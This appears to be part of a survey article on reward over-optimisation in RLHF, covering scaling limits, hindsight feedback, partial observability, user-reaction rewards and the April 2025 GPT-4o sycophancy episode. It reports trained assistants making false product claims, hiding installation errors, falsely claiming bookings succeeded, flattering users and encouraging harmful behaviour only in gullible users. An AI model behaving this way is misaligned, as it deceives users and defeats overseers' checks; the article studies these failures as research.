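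Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were little better than chance. For a given distance from the original model, the KL penalty gave no measurable improvement in the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

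### How much feedback buys how much improvement

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed a question that Gao and colleagues had left open, namely how the possible improvement depends on the number of comparisons. In their mathematical model, no policy can gain more than

σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among replies, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given reply is relevant to a new prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit. If p is 0.01 and there are 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 5.3, so a policy can gain at most 3.3 standard deviations, and raising K above 5.3 doesn't change this. With a million comparisons, a hundred times as many, the limit rises by only a little over a third, to 4.5.

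The researchers tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of feedback, they found the best-of-*n* setting that gave the highest gold score. This peak grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of M. With the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and both fitted far better than a straight line. The pattern also held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

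The formula sets an upper limit, so it explains why improvement levels off better than why quality then falls. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work. If the result holds in those tests, developers can't expect to avoid over-optimisation just by buying more labels of the same kind.

Fresh labels on the model's new behaviour may help more. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds of retraining the reward model as the policy changed. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Training without a reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern across different training methods and model sizes, sometimes before a model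 has finished its first pass through the training data.

### How much better?

A comparison is *ordinal* feedback, which only ranks the options. *Cardinal* feedback also measures how much better one option is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that alignment needs cardinal feedback because training involves trade-offs between prompts.

Suppose a developer must choose between two models by comparing their answers to three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better spelling or style on the other two. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2, model A is much better overall.

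Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always choose the right model from comparisons of replies. Suppose two developers agree on which reply is better for every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. They would give identical comparisons, so any algorithm would choose the same model for both, and one of them would get the wrong model. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't help. Almost everyone will prefer correct spelling to a misspelling and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally large.

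The proof shows that an algorithm must fail for some set of preferences, but not how often this happens. Whitfill and Slocum show that trade-offs occur with DPO (direct preference optimisation), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Performance improved overall but got worse on 27% of the examples they tracked.

One proposal is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. The reward model then learns to make the difference between the two rewards equal that amount. The researchers collected more than 25,000 such judgments, which reportedly took people only 6–10% longer than plain comparisons.

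In the most direct test, raters chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. A version of DPO that used the payment figures favoured the model the rater preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and the payment version was right in 44 of them. In a simulation with exact information about preference strength, the gain in average reward was about 50%, but human judges can't supply that precision.

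The results were weaker when the researchers trained a full chatbot on the human payment figures:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with payment figures |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred reply | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

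The payment version was no better at picking winners overall (the difference was a negligible half a percentage point), but it did somewhat better on the pairs people cared about and worse on style, as the theory predicts. Both models still lost to GPT-4 more than 94% of the time.

The main objection is that people are bad at giving numbers. Ghafouri and colleagues point to old experiments in which people chose A over B but rated B higher, so the answer to an added question about strength could contradict the comparison instead of refining it. Whitfill and Slocum's method avoids part of this problem because the judge sees both replies and gives a figure for the difference between them. Money is also a familiar scale. But nobody in the study had to pay, and the method assumes that $5 is worth five times as much as $1 to everyone.

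Different people's figures also have to be comparable. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's figures by their standard deviation, which stops rich or extravagant raters from dominating. But this also erases real differences in how much people care. If one rater sees only trivial differences and another sees only dangerous ones, dividing will make their figures look equally large.

Another option, which they leave for future work, is to ask people to choose between lotteries. If a judge ranks three replies A, B and C, in that order, and would take B for certain over a coin toss between A and C, then B is worth more to that judge than the midpoint between A and C. Changing the odds until the judge has no preference would show exactly where B lies between them. The judge never has to give a number, but has to answer several questions where plain comparisons would need only one or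 two.

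## Approval given before the consequences are known

A reward model lets a judge spend as long as necessary on a reply, but extra time doesn't help much if the reply hasn't had any effects yet. People approve of advice before they follow it, code before it runs on real data, and plans before anyone carries them out.

Suppose a buyer who needs a television with an 8K screen asks a shopping assistant that can see a table of the products on sale. None of the three televisions has an 8K screen, but the assistant confidently replies that the first one does. The delighted buyer orders it and gives the conversation five stars. The television that arrives has a 4K screen, but by then the rating has already rewarded the assistant's false answer.

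Three faults in the judging can lead to rewards like this:

- **Judging too early.** A week later, the same buyer would have given one star.
- **Seeing only part of what was done.** The assistant had the product table, but the buyer had only the assistant's description of it. Someone with the table could have marked the answer wrong immediately.
- **Liking what doesn't help.** A compliment on the buyer's good taste may earn an extra star even from someone who knows every specification.

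Waiting helps judges who decide too early, and showing more of the work helps those who see only part of it. Neither is sure to help with flattery, because people may still enjoy it after they have seen its effects.

### Asking after the purchase

In *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop much like this one. Each conversation was about one of ten kinds of product, with three items on offer. Each item had a price and eight features, which the assistant could see but the buyer had to ask about. The buyer then chose an item or left without one.

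The researchers measured the buyer's real benefit, or "true utility". It was 0 if the buyer bought nothing and −1 if the item didn't meet the buyer's requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so a buyer who paid $1,600 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 got 0.625.

A large language model played both the buyer and the judge. It compared pairs of conversations, and the researchers trained the assistant on 10,000 of these comparisons. In the ordinary version, the judge chose as soon as the conversations ended. In the hindsight version, the researchers first told the judge whether the purchased item met the requirement. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter assistant, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

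| Training method | When the judge chose | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

No outcome is worse than −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated buyers bought something unsuitable. Their satisfaction was nearly perfect. The same pattern appeared when the assistant recommended restaurants or courses.

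This can also work with simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as its predictions don't depend on what the assistant told the buyer. A false claim about the screen then can't make the simulated television better. When the small assistant model also simulated the outcomes, its true utility after PPO training was still positive, at 0.12.

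The researchers then had 200 people use assistants trained in the two ways:

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why developers could miss the problem. People rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought.

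The shop setting suits hindsight because one fact determines whether a purchase succeeded. Participants tested the assistants but didn't supply the training judgments, and they chose from fixed questions with prepared answers. Those who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't show whether the assistant had talked them out of a suitable item. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in many stages.

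### Judges who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of judges who see only part of what the agent does. The judge sees a record of the agent's work, such as a log, forms a belief about what might have happened, and rates the record by the average value of those possibilities. Standard RLHF treats this rating as a measure of what did happen, so it trains the agent to produce records that look good.

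In one example, an assistant installs software while the judge reads the log. The assistant can skip a difficult package, try to install it openly, or try with a command that hides error messages. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, a success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, and skipping the package 0. A hidden failure is worth −7, because the user doesn't find out that something is broken. An open attempt is then worth 0.5 on average and a hidden one −0.5.

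If the log contains nothing about the package, the judge can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. A judge who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values such a log at 0.2 × −7 = −1.4. An attempt with hidden errors therefore appears to be worth (6 − 1.4) / 2 = 2.3, compared with 0.5 for an open attempt, and the assistant learns to hide errors. It will stop only if the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/7, because such a log then looks worse than an error message.

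Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent improves its rating by making the judge overestimate its work more. A judge who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the agent sacrifices real value to keep the judge from underestimating its work. If a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, a suspicious judge may assume that the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to print a long report that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

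Suppose that the same events always produce the same record, and that RLHF settles on a policy that looks best but isn't. Compared with any truly best policy that looks worse, this policy provably shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes a judge whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so real judges may add other errors.

A developer who knew what the judge believed after seeing each record could correct for those beliefs. In four small tests with simulated judges, this correction led to the best policy three times, and standard RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so the judge's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. More feedback of this kind cannot separate them. Real people's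 beliefs also vary and are hard to measure.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that seemed to confirm that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave human evaluators three minutes to check an answer against the passage or ten minutes to test a program.

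After training, people approved of 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, but the share of correct output barely changed. People also accepted more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

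The trained models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that people wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that during training it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models judging it had no way to recognise one because they didn't see the passages at all. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

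Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both it and the language model the full passages. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward rose. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the language model learned little, but its accuracy still didn't fall as its reward rose. The original result may therefore also have depended on the older language model or the lack of reasoning.

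Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The original paper's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full passage, but they reply that those judges had other aids. The people in the 2024 experiment accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, and the new analysis doesn't change that. But the experiment is better evidence of what happens when the source of reward can't see the relevant facts than of what ordinary RLHF does.

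### How users' reactions become reward

Paid raters usually judge somebody else's conversation. A company with millions of users can also learn from people's reactions to their own conversations, which cost almost nothing to collect:

- A thumbs up, a thumbs down or a heart is a label on one reply. A model learns to predict the probability of that label, and this probability can serve as the reward.
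- An edit creates a comparison, with the user's corrected version preferred to the original.
- A follow-up message such as "that's not what I asked for" is feedback on the previous reply, once a program has interpreted it.
- Continuing the conversation, or asking for a new version of the reply, can count as a weak sign of approval or disapproval.

Follow-up messages are common but ambiguous. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users tried again with a clarification, refinement or complaint in 26.5% of messages, and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%. People who trained robots and virtual dogs mostly gave more praise than blame, but chatbot users have little reason to praise a reply when no one has asked for a rating.

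Learning from such messages has had mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether a model learns more from the content of users' feedback than from whether it is positive or negative. The content helped on a test of short questions, but not on longer and more complex ones. A program must also avoid treating every new message as a judgment of the previous response. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that learns from follow-ups without a separate reward model. In its example, a user asks for a friendly email and then for the product of 27 and 4, and the unrelated second request has almost no effect on the credit for the email.

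### Hearts and goodbyes

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on the heart reactions users can leave on its replies. Only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart. The researchers collected a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict which replies would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in real hearts.

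They then trained three versions of the chatbot. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three, but the weight for predicted hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
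| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain was 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The chatbot became more cheerful, and with the highest weight it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who weren't leaving. In the training data, replies with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tended to leave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model therefore rewarded goodbyes, which were a sign that a conversation had gone well, not a cause of it. It was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, so it would have been little use against the shopping assistant's false claim.

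A later project at Meta relied less on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. The researchers also predicted users' reactions, but found the data noisy even after filtering. They used only two of these predictions, and only to help select training examples: whether the user would continue within ten minutes and whether the user would give a thumbs up.

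Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased how widely or deeply people used the product, by up to 8.8% on one measure and 19.4% on the other. A reward model trained on comparisons from user conversations scored version 12's replies as better more than 70% of the time, but real engagement fell. The team took this as over-optimisation and afterwards tried to keep such win rates below 65%.

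Engagement was also the project's stated goal, so these results don't show whether the conversations benefited people. Someone may spend longer with a chatbot because it is helpful or entertaining, or because they find it hard to stop.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was markedly *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

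The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI considered this signal useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and the company believes that the new reward, together with changes involving memory and newer data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably contributed, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects, so nobody outside the company can tell how much.

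The standard evaluations before release looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. The user trial had much the same weakness as the new reward. Both relied on what people liked at the time, so a model that had learned to please users would have done well on either.

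By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would address the problem of people judging too early, but some people may stay satisfied with flattery for a long time.

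### Finding the users who can be fooled

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the risk before the GPT-4o episode, with language models playing the users. In one setting, a booking assistant tried to buy a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant admitted the error, and after a few rounds of training it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse and gave good ratings if they got it. The chatbot learned to encourage the behaviour.

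Most real users wouldn't reward such encouragement, so the researchers also tried a mixed population in which only 2% of the simulated users gave positive feedback for harmful support. Background notes in the prompt described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the notes distinguished the two groups in other ways. Someone who looked only at the average rating, or spot-checked typical conversations, could easily miss this.

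Two remedies had limited success. The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but the harmful behaviour remained even when these made up 75% of the data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from claiming false successes, but the assistant learned to discourage people from booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the harmful models.

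The experiment shows what training on exploitable feedback can do, but not how often real users give such feedback. Paid raters may be harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate its reply.

### When to ask for the verdict

The shopping assistant's owner could ask buyers for a rating at the end of the conversation, when the parcel arrives, or a year later. A later rating reflects more of the consequences, but fewer buyers will respond, and more unrelated events, such as a rude courier or a power surge, will affect their ratings.

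Suppose the owner wants to compare honest answers with false ones. For the gap between two average ratings to be twice its standard error, so that chance alone would rarely produce one as large, the owner needs 8 × variance / gap² ratings of each kind of answer. The number of conversations is this figure divided by the share of buyers who respond. With invented but plausible numbers:

| Time of rating | Honest minus false | Variance | Buyers who respond | Conversations needed per kind of answer |
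|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of conversation | −0.5 | 1 | 20% | 160 |
| Parcel arrives | +1 | 2 | 5% | 320 |
| One year later | +1.25 | 10 | 1% | 5,120 |

Asking for the rating at the earliest point gives a clear answer in the fewest conversations, but that answer is wrong. Waiting until the parcel arrives takes twice as many conversations and gives the right answer. Waiting a year takes 16 times as many again and adds little, unless the owner cares how long the television lasts. The best time to ask for a rating is soon after the consequence that matters.

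The calculation leaves out two other problems with waiting. If a buyer consulted the assistant ten times during the year, a single verdict on the year must be divided among ten conversations. The verdict may also apply to a model that no longer exists. Nie and colleagues released a new version about every five weeks, so feedback that took six months would apply to a model five versions old. Their reward models also lost accuracy quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 73% of the annotators' choices in that month's batch but only 57% in October's. The annotators had read the conversations in these batches but not taken part in them.

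Liang and colleagues calculate how much a judge can miss by looking only N steps ahead. When the judge compares two policies, the error in the difference between their returns is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 1 after 21 steps. With γ = 0.99, it takes about 460 steps to fall to 1. A short wait is therefore enough only when distant consequences matter much less than immediate ones.

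Simulated hindsight avoids most of this trade-off because each conversation gets a verdict immediately, with no doubt about which conversation the verdict belongs to. It works if the simulator can predict the consequence that matters. Predicting how someone will feel three years after leaving a job is much harder than checking a television against a specification, and the simulator's mistakes would be passed on to the assistant in training. The assistant may also find ways to influence the outcome itself. MONA avoids that risk by not basing the overseer's approval on observed outcomes, but the overseer then has to predict them.

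Another option is an early reaction that predicts a later result. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. If half of all users normally stay, that would raise the share to only 52%. This is a correlation, and training can break it, because a chatbot that earns hearts from users by saying goodbye gives them no reason to return. The researchers caution that signals such as retention are much harder to predict from individual replies.

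A judge's incomplete view is sometimes easier to fix than a delay. The shop's owner can give the judge the product table, and a software company can give raters the full log. Where a full inspection takes a lot of work, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few of these with many judgments that take less. They also suggest letting the judge question the agent about what it did, but nobody yet knows how to ensure the answers are honest.

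Late judgments may be most useful for comparing whole models. If a company assigns users to two models at random and asks about the results months later, it can compare the average results without knowing which replies caused them, provided enough users answer. Nie and colleagues compared models this way in seven-day trials and found the problem with version 12 that the reward model had not detected. However, the trial has to measure something other than immediate approval, or it will pass a sycophantic model, as OpenAI's did.
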